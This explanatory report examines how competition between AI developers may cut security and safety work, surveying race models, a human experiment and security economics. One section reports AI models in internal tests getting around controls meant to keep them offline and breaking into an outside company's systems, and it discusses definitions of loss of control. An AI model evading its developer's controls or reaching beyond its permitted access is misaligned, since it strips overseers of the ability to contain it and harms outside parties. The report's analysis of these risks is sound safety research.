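# How an AI race can raise organisational risk and so make malicious use and loss of control more likely

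## The claim and the terms it uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) race is a contest in which companies or states gain from reaching some level of AI capability before their rivals. One common worry is that a company rushing to compete may spend less on guarding its models and checking how they behave. It would then be easier for thieves to steal a model and use it to cause harm, and harder for the company to notice when a model acts against the company's wishes.

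Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) state the argument briefly in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in a section on how different risks connect. In their example, companies are under competitive pressure to develop AI quickly. One company saves money on information security, and one of its AI systems leaks. This makes it more likely that someone with malicious intent will get hold of the system and use it. They conclude that a race can raise the chance of malicious use indirectly, by first making companies more prone to accidents and leaks.

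In their other scenario, a research team works at a company with poor safety habits during an intense race, and it mistakes general gains in capability for progress on safety. Some work improves both. For example, training a model to please its users makes it less abusive and also better at planning and writing code. The mistake speeds up development of more capable models, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. Faster development also adds to the competitive pressure, so companies put even less effort into control. Eventually one of them releases a very powerful system and people lose control of it.

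Both scenarios are illustrations. Hendrycks and colleagues assign them no probabilities and cite no AI company where either sequence ran from start to finish.

### Why the race and the organisation come earlier

The scenarios link four sources of catastrophic risk that Hendrycks and colleagues otherwise treat separately:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or to hand decisions over to them.
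- **Organisational risks:** accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that build them.
- **Rogue AIs:** people fail to control systems more intelligent than they are.

In their conclusion they call all four "proximate causes", meaning causes close to the harm. The term fits malicious use and rogue AIs better than it fits a race or a badly run company, because the latter two usually don't hurt anyone until a person misuses a model or a model does something its developer did not want. But an organisation's mistake sometimes causes bad output directly. Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally flipped the sign of a training reward while tidying their code, and a model meant to give uplifting answers produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight.

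Other overviews give competition less prominence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the main risks as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human values) and systemic risks. It treats race dynamics, accidents and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers" that make all of these more likely and more severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions and has no separate category for racing or poor organisation.

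*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, an event as a change in circumstances, and a consequence as what the event leads to. In its pathway for biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin also uses the broader term "risk source" for anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with something else. A race and an underfunded security team are both risk sources in this sense. Adding separate estimates of "race risk" and "misuse risk" would therefore count some catastrophes twice.

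### Developers, weights and safeguards

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines them by computing power, which is easier to measure than capability. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that reached the frontier with less computing power would not be covered.

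A frontier developer's most sensitive possession is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With suitable hardware and software, anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. They can retrain it to drop the refusals its developer taught it, and the developer can't stop them by suspending an account. The weights are also trivial to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a leak or hack could quickly spread a system beyond its developer's control, after which recalling it would be nearly impossible.

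Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do or who can use it, such as trained refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring. They are separate from the security that protects the model's weights. A company might protect its weights well and still sell a product that helps almost anyone with almost any request, or it might restrict the product carefully and leave the weights poorly protected.

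Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before release and with fewer safeguards. It is easy to overlook, partly because "deploy" usually suggests customers. Senate Bill 53 uses the word only for making a model available to third parties, but it also requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Internal controls are the measures a developer applies to its own models in-house, such as isolating them from the internet and monitoring what they do.

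### How a model gets out

A model can end up somewhere new through theft, an accidental leak, open release or escape. These have different causes, but people often call them all "leaks".

In a theft, someone deliberately takes the model, or the knowledge behind it, without permission. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, hackers reportedly entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and took details about the design of the company's technology. The article describes a theft of secrets and does not mention weights. Thefts may also go unreported. Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

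An AI system can leak by accident, without anyone stealing it. For instance, an engineer might save a copy of the weights in an online folder and forget to restrict access. This example is hypothetical, and Hendrycks and colleagues discuss accidental leaks only in general terms.

Deliberate open release is a decision to publish a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that openly releases a system with biological research skills, hoping to speed up medicine and save lives. If the team has misjudged the danger, the result may be as bad as a theft. Uncontrolled release means a model reaching people or systems outside the developer's control without a decision to release it, so deliberate open release does not count, however harmful the result.

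Finally, a model may get out through its own actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and ran under reduced safeguards. OpenAI later quarantined that model's weights. The escape consisted of agents reaching into other organisations' computers, and did not depend on anyone taking a copy of the weights.

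Whether this was also a loss of control depends on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, policy papers and research and found no consensus. A major disagreement is over whether control can be regained. Several definitions, including the one in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, require that there is no clear way to regain it, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

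This report uses the broad sense of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot promptly detect, stop or reverse. This sense is more useful for studying what companies do because it includes events they can still learn from. The July incident qualifies because agents had first gained unintended internet access in late May, and OpenAI did not connect its models' activity to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20. The incident would probably rank as a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues.

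### What counts as organisational risk

Organisational risk is the chance that a developer's structure, habits or spending will allow a serious accident, leak or theft. Some cases are hard to classify under this definition.

The definition of organisational risk used here includes cases where a company's leaders know that a model is dangerous and go ahead anyway, because it depends on what the company's structure allowed, not on what its executives knew. Hendrycks and colleagues class organisational risks as accidental, but their own story about weak safety culture includes a clear warning. A chief risk officer tells fellow executives that the company's protections against misuse will not hold up for a more capable model. They overrule the officer, and one of them remarks that competitors do much less. Terrorists later use the company's newest model to steal nuclear and biological secrets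 from government systems, a disaster the executives did not want, though they had accepted the danger. Grey and Segerie would put this case under a separate heading, since they list corporate indifference apart from accidents.

A lone dishonest employee who copies the weights is harder to classify. The employee is a malicious actor, and the company is in one sense the victim, but the company decided how many people could reach the weights and whether one person could move them without a colleague's approval. California's legislature took a similar view when it required large frontier developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommend careful screening of staff and a division of duties. It makes sense to count the employee's intent as malicious use and the ease of the theft as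 organisational risk.

A careful company may still lose its model weights to a foreign intelligence service. The theft reflects organisational risk, however good the company's reputation, if the company could realistically have stopped the attack by changing its structure, habits or budget. Otherwise, the theft mostly reflects the attacker's strength. Even then, the company chose to train a model worth stealing before anyone knew how to protect it, and a race may well influence that choice. Hendrycks and colleagues want a company's security to match the value and danger of what it holds, which may eventually require security as good as or better than that of the best government agencies.

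### The claim as premises

The argument depends on there being a race and on the race making organisations less careful. It then splits into two branches, one in which less care leads to theft and leaks that make malicious use more likely, and another in which it weakens internal controls and makes loss of control more likely. One branch could be wrong without affecting the other. Every premise is about what becomes more likely than it would be with less competition, so even a very small increase would make it true in a strict sense.

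1. **Developers are in a race.** For this to hold, developers must face competitive pressure, meaning a cost they expect to bear if they move more slowly than their rivals. Evidence against it would include release dates and budgets that do not respond to what rivals do, or signs that a company arriving second loses little by it.

2. **The race lowers spending or care on protections.** The best evidence against this would be companies that protect their models as well, or better, when competition intensifies, perhaps because they fear that rivals will steal their work. Total spending is a poor guide, since a security budget can double while the danger it has to meet triples. It would also count against the premise if developers with no serious rivals turned out to be just as careless, because the carelessness would then need some other explanation.

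3. **Weaker security makes theft and leaks likelier.** This sounds almost true by definition, but it could fail in practice. If the most capable attackers can defeat any defence a company could afford, and less capable ones rarely try, then moderate cuts or increases in security would change very little.

4. **Theft and leaks make malicious use likelier.** Thieves might want a model only to copy it commercially. People who do want to cause harm might lack the hardware, materials or skill to make use of stolen weights, or might already have an equally capable model that anyone can download. They might also simply use the developer's public product, as the terrorists do in the story of the overruled risk officer, where nobody steals a model at all. The more often any of these holds, the less a theft adds.

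5. **Weaker internal controls make loss of control likelier.** Two opposite findings would count against this. Models might turn out to follow their developers' intentions reliably even when nobody restricts or watches them, in which case the controls would have little to prevent. Or highly capable models might defeat strict controls about as easily as lax ones. Similar rates of serious incidents at strict and lax developers would point the same way, provided that both were equally good at noticing them.

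## Why competing developers may choose speed over safety

Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could use for its next model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this by a common name, the "alignment tax". A company without rivals loses little except time by doing safety work, but a company in a race may lose first place.

Since 2013, economists and AI researchers have built formal models of the choice between speed and safety. These models can show which conditions would lead a sensible company to cut safety, though they can't prove that real companies behave that way. The conditions matter because in some of the models, competition makes firms more cautious.

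### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

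In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and points out that enmity also depends on the market. Enmity is low if coming first brings only a small advantage, and firms could lower it by agreeing to share the winner's profits.

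Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Only the top two teams matter in this case, and the gap between their capabilities is the lead. The leader has to work out how much safety it can afford before the second team decides to overtake it:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing safety below s − lead.
2. If the second team overtakes, its expected payoff is its own chance of avoiding disaster, which is just under s − lead.
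3. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader avoids disaster, so its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s.
4. Staying behind is at least as good as overtaking when (1 − e) × s ≥ s − lead. This simplifies to s ≤ lead/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can get, because its payoff from winning is s. But if it set s above lead/e, the second team would overtake it. The leader therefore chooses s = lead/e, or s = 1 if lead/e is more than 1.

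With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could overtake by setting its own safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 from staying behind. When the leader chooses 0.4, the second team would expect slightly less than 0.2 from overtaking and exactly 0.2 from staying behind, so it stays behind. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead is unchanged, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.2 to avoid being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

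Every team in this model understands the danger and takes it into account. The leader wins, but it is less safe than it would like to be because the second team could otherwise overtake it. Anything that narrows the lead, including theft of the leader's AI model, lowers the leader's safety further.

### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is low, teams differ little in skill, so cutting safety can easily decide the race. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so a larger field tends to leave the leader with a smaller lead and less room for precautions. If μ and e are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

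Knowledge about rivals also tends to raise the risk. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has to choose its safety level, s, without that information. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster is then 50% for two teams, compared with 67% when they know each other's capabilities.

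The difference is larger when enmity is lower. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, teams choose complete safety if they know neither team's capability, but the chance of disaster is 42% if they know both. A large lead can't raise safety above complete safety, but a small lead that both teams know about can push it close to 0. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster rises to 56%.

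Armstrong and colleagues find an exception to the result that more teams raise the risk. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters enough. In that case only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

The model's simplicity limits what it can show. Each team chooses once, at the same time as the others, so it can't respond to what they do. The model also assumes that each unit of safety slows a team by a fixed amount, which is doubtful for some protections. For example, a company that secures its weights well may slow down very little.

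### Budgets and the number of firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) describe firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work.) If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its own to speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

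They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, yet they still race. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. No company can escape the pressure to race alone, but a rule that binds all of them would relieve it.

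The effect of extra resources on risk also changes at the critical number of firms. More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it can also lower the risk, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its work on speed, but above that number it raises the risk. A company's safety budget may grow and still become a smaller share of its total spending.

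### When danger makes firms slow down

If a disaster would ruin every firm, a high enough risk should make even selfish firms cautious. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out how high that risk must be. In their model, two firms choose their speed of development from moment to moment and can react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face some risk per unit of time, called the hazard, of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Instead of racing, the firms can keep level with safety knowledge, which is called "pacing".

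As a simplified example, suppose the hazard is constant and safety advances at half of firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own progress adds 2 to its profit growth rate, and its rival's progress subtracts 1. If both firms slow down to match safety, each firm's growth rate falls by 0.5, half the difference between 2 and 1. If only one slows down, its growth rate falls by 1, half of 2, because its rival keeps taking business from it at full speed.

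When the hazard is below 0.5, firms lose more than they gain by slowing down, even if both do it, so restraint can't last. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would rather slow down together, but each would still race against a rival that always races, so either mutual restraint or mutual racing can persist. Above 1, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival is racing, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

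Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how high the hazard is, but real companies have to guess, and they disagree. Executives who wrongly believed the hazard was low would keep racing in conditions where the model predicts restraint.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If rivals can see a firm's new models only after a delay, when it releases them, the firm can secretly speed up and build a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of hazard, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing about rivals' progress makes things worse, because teams choose only once. Knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut safety, and they have no later chance to reward restraint or respond to a breach. AI companies release models repeatedly and watch each other, so the newer result about delays is probably the better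 guide to their behaviour.

Competition can also make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can either release a product now or test it for a period first. Releasing early wins market share. It also shows whether the technology is safe, and the other firm learns a lot from this because the two products are built in similar ways. When the risk that the technology is unsafe is fairly low, competition can push the firms to release too early. At higher levels of risk, each may wait to see whether the other's release is safe. At still higher levels, neither releases early, whether or not they compete.

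The waiting result depends on the firms being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That is realistic for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, but much less so for model weights that someone has stolen or leaked.

### One estimate of the size of the effect

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster companies develop AI when they compete. He models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

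He compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three companies, at the level that is best for them jointly. He also removes only the contest, by letting a lottery decide who gets the prize.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
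| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Two effects explain the difference between the first row and the last. Each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Each can also take the prize from the others by finishing sooner. Gan compares regimes by their "hurdle", the reduction in danger that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. For a racing company the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

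With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5. Under the common rule, the hurdle is 0.25%. In Gan's units, 8.3% means lowering the total hazard by 0.083. A total hazard of 1.39 gives a 75% chance of catastrophe.

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If he removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%, which makes the average 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives every private benefit of speed three times the weight it should have. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full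 speed instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, and picks the value of κ that makes this their best choice. The model therefore assumes how fast companies will race, and shows how strong the contest must be for them to do so and how much slower they would go under a common rule. 69 months would require the companies to stop nearly all capability research. If the common rule can add at most 12 months, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

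If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50% research share the companies' best choice. One reason is that a company moving quickly through a short, dangerous period spends less time exposed to the danger. The same is true if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. He argues that the right figure for his model should be higher than most estimates because it applies to a takeoff at full speed, but anyone who thinks the danger is small has little reason to accept his numbers.

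Adding companies also makes the race riskier in Gan's model. When he fixes the total danger at a given speed regardless of the number of companies, two companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50%, and four spend 95%, the most the model allows. When each extra company adds its own danger, the share spent on capability research can fall as companies are added, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

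In his main results, Gan fixes the share of computing power used for safety at 5%. His model therefore describes companies moving too fast for safety research to keep up, but does not show that they cut their safety budgets. It also leaves out information security. Gan applies the model to particular policies and finds, for instance, that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for all companies.

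### People in an imitation race

Modellers assume that people respond to incentives in a calculated way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and paired them up, each playing a technology company. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

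In each round, both players chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

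Choosing Unsafe carried a private risk, because a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. But behaviour in the 60% and 90% groups was almost identical, and taste for risk had no significant effect.

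They added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and it differed from the other two. But the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference. A figure caption describes more Unsafe play at the higher risks, while the regression coefficients and the discussion indicate less.

Fernández Domingos and Han found their headline results through exploratory analysis, looking for patterns after their planned tests had failed. The clearest pattern is that people copied their rivals. In a regression with no interaction terms, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4 (coefficient 0.863). In a fuller version, it multiplies the odds by about 1.9 (coefficient 0.640, p = 0.001) for someone who had just played Safe and was in an average position in the race.

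The evidence that players choose Unsafe more often when they are behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to this finding. In the fullest regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead cuts a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without a control for first-round behaviour, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead is instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

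Even the copying looks less certain in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others overall. In that analysis, the coefficient on a rival's last choice is 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because everyone in it had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the same technology alone. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas the catastrophes in the models affect everyone. The results do suggest that people in a race respond to what their rivals do, and that raising a personal risk from 60% to 90% did not make them noticeably more careful.

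### Whether there is a race to win

In all of these models, being first brings some advantage. The first premise of the argument is that AI developers face such an advantage, or at least expect to. The case for this premise is stronger for companies than for countries.

Choi and colleagues list several reasons why an AI company might gain by being early. Its users generate data that improve its models, and it can use better models to speed up its own research. Customers who have built their work around its system also find it expensive to switch. These are good reasons to expect an advantage, but they don't show how large it would be. The advantage needn't be overwhelming. With the values that Gan fits, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time.

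For countries, the usual claim is that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows that this claim assumes the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. That would require a sudden leap in capability and some way to defeat rivals' nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up. If the main benefits came from using AI throughout the economy, the first country to develop it would not necessarily gain the most.

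Katzke and Futerman also argue that the dominant view in US politics was that the country should keep a general lead in technology over China, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. In November 2024 a commission that reports to Congress had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, but when Katzke and Futerman wrote, such ideas had not significantly changed US industrial or military policy. Policy may have changed since. Their argument also does not rule out a race between companies, which can compete fiercely for customers whatever their governments want.

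People also disagree about whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither competed. Those who favour racing often describe it this way. If they are right, an agreement to stop would need strong enforcement, because each side would always gain by cheating. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out this reasoning and rejects it, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest and makes its opponents more likely to race.

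*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes a related argument with arithmetic. If the other side has paused, building alone brings victory if the AI works and doom if it doesn't, while pausing too leaves things as they are. If p is the chance of doom, W the value of winning and D the size of the loss from doom, building alone is worth (1 − p) × W − p × D. This is negative, and so worse than pausing, when p is higher than W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

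Below the threshold, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Katzke and Futerman similarly call the situation a trust dilemma, in which countries prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will. The middle range of hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model has much the same structure.

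The threshold depends on how the people in charge see the stakes, which may differ from how everyone else sees them. A commenter on the essay suggests that a leader might see superintelligence as a way to escape ageing and death. If such a leader valued winning as much as they feared doom, the threshold would rise to 50%. The essay's calculation also gives both sides the same estimate of the danger. If the threshold is 10% and one side puts the chance of doom at 2% while the other puts it at 20%, the first will want to build regardless of what the second does. If the second realises this, it will want to build too.

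So calling the race a prisoner's dilemma is premature, but it might still turn out to be one. That depends mainly on how dangerous the leading developers think their own work is. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero".

### What belief alone can do

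Competitive pressure depends on what a developer expects, so a mistaken expectation can also create it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a true lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.8. If the leader and its rival both believed that the lead was only 0.1, the leader would choose 0.2. This mistake about the size of the lead would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. A team that overestimated how much it would lose by coming second would make a similar error, since it would act as though enmity were higher.

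A false belief about a rival's intentions can do as much damage. The table below puts illustrative numbers on the payoffs in the LessWrong essay: winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and the chance of doom is 20%. Each cell shows one side's expected payoff. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | The other side pauses | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −2.6 |
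| **Build** | −1.0 | −1.8 |

This is a stag hunt, in which both sides would do best if both paused. But if one side thinks there is more than about a 56% chance that the other will build, its best choice is to build as well. If losing is worth −5 instead of −1, that threshold falls to about 29%. Fear of losing can therefore make a side give up on cooperation at a much lower level of suspicion, although, as the essay correctly points out, it can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

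Choi and colleagues find the same pattern between companies. In part of their model, it is stable for both firms to hold back, but also for both to release too early, each only because it expects the other to. They call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". Once both firms have released their products, their fears look justified, and nobody can easily tell that both would have waited if each had expected the other to.

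A race that exists only in people's minds still reduces safety, but better information could end it. Katzke and Futerman think that countries could check whether others were keeping an agreement, because a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian uses of AI. Companies would find this harder while their rivals keep their most advanced models in-house. In a true prisoner's dilemma, proof that a rival had paused would not end the race, because a developer would still gain by going ahead alone.

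## Why security and safety work are easy to cut

AI developers pay for many separate protections, although most models of AI races represent safety as a single quantity that a developer can raise or lower. Some protections guard the developer's own property, such as its model weights, while others mainly protect people outside the company. A race affects the two kinds differently, and may even lead a company to guard its weights better.

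### How much security a company will buy

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm should spend on security. The firm estimates how likely an attack is, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how much a breach would cost the firm. Each extra dollar of security lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its own expected loss by only one dollar.

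Suppose a developer is certain that someone will try to steal a model. The thief succeeds with probability 0.4/(1 + z), where z is the developer's extra spending on security in units of $100 million. Gordon and Loeb analyse this formula, but the numbers here are invented. If theft would cost the developer $1 billion, its expected loss plus its extra spending, in the same units, is 10 × 0.4/(1 + z) + z. This total is lowest when (1 + z)² = 4, so z = 1, or $100 million of extra spending.

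The developer therefore spends $100 million on security and accepts the remaining 20% chance of theft. The spending halves the chance from 40% and saves $200 million in expected losses. Another $100 million would lower the chance only to about 13% and save $67 million. Gordon and Loeb show that with this formula, a firm should never spend more than 25% of the loss it would expect without extra security. The developer's $100 million is exactly 25% of its $400 million expected loss.

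Suppose that the theft would also cost outsiders $3 billion, perhaps because criminals use the model for cyberattacks. If the developer counted those losses too, it would choose z = 3, and the chance of theft would be 10%. The extra $200 million of security would save outsiders $300 million in expected losses but save the developer only $100 million, so a self-interested developer won't pay for it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise argues that a firm may rationally spend too little on cybersecurity when part of the damage falls on others.

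This gap exists even if the developer has no rivals. It depends on who bears the losses from a failure. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the security researcher Ross Anderson, illustrates this with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

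### How a race raises the price of security

Anderson also explains why software companies often release products before securing them. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, and the first copy costs far more to make than later ones. Both conditions, like the switching costs that Choi and colleagues describe, favour the firm that reaches the market first. Anderson calls the resulting attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational in many such markets. It is a poor policy for model weights, because securing a later version does not recover weights that have already been stolen.

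Security can also make a product less attractive. Anderson argues that strict access controls in Windows would have made work harder for the outside programmers Microsoft needed to attract. AI developers face a similar problem when their filters block some harmless requests, because businesses building on their models may move to a competitor with fewer restrictions.

Customers can't easily reward good security either, because they can't see it. Anderson compares security products to used cars. If half the cars on sale are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay about $2,000 at most. Owners of the good cars then have little reason to sell. Similarly, a developer that guards its weights unusually well may be unable to charge more for it.

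In a race, security work costs more mainly because it delays the next model. Suppose every $100 million of security work causes a delay that loses the developer another $150 million in business. Each unit of security then costs 2.5 times as much. The developer's best choice falls from $100 million of security work (z = 1) to about $26 million (z = 0.26), and the chance of theft rises from 20% to about 32%. Expected losses to outsiders rise from $600 million to about $950 million, even though nobody at the company has misjudged the danger or broken a rule.

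### How a race can strengthen security

A race also makes the AI model more valuable to its owner, because a rival that stole it could catch up almost at once. Gordon and Loeb include this kind of loss in their model. Suppose theft would now cost the developer $2.5 billion instead of $1 billion, while security still costs 2.5 times as much as before. The two changes cancel out, so the developer returns to $100 million of security work and the chance of theft returns to 20%.

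With this formula, the chance of theft is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the price of security to the developer's own loss. If racing raises the loss by a larger percentage than the price, it makes theft less likely. With security at its original price, a developer that stood to lose $4 billion itself would choose z = 3, as it would have in the earlier example if it had counted the outsiders' losses.

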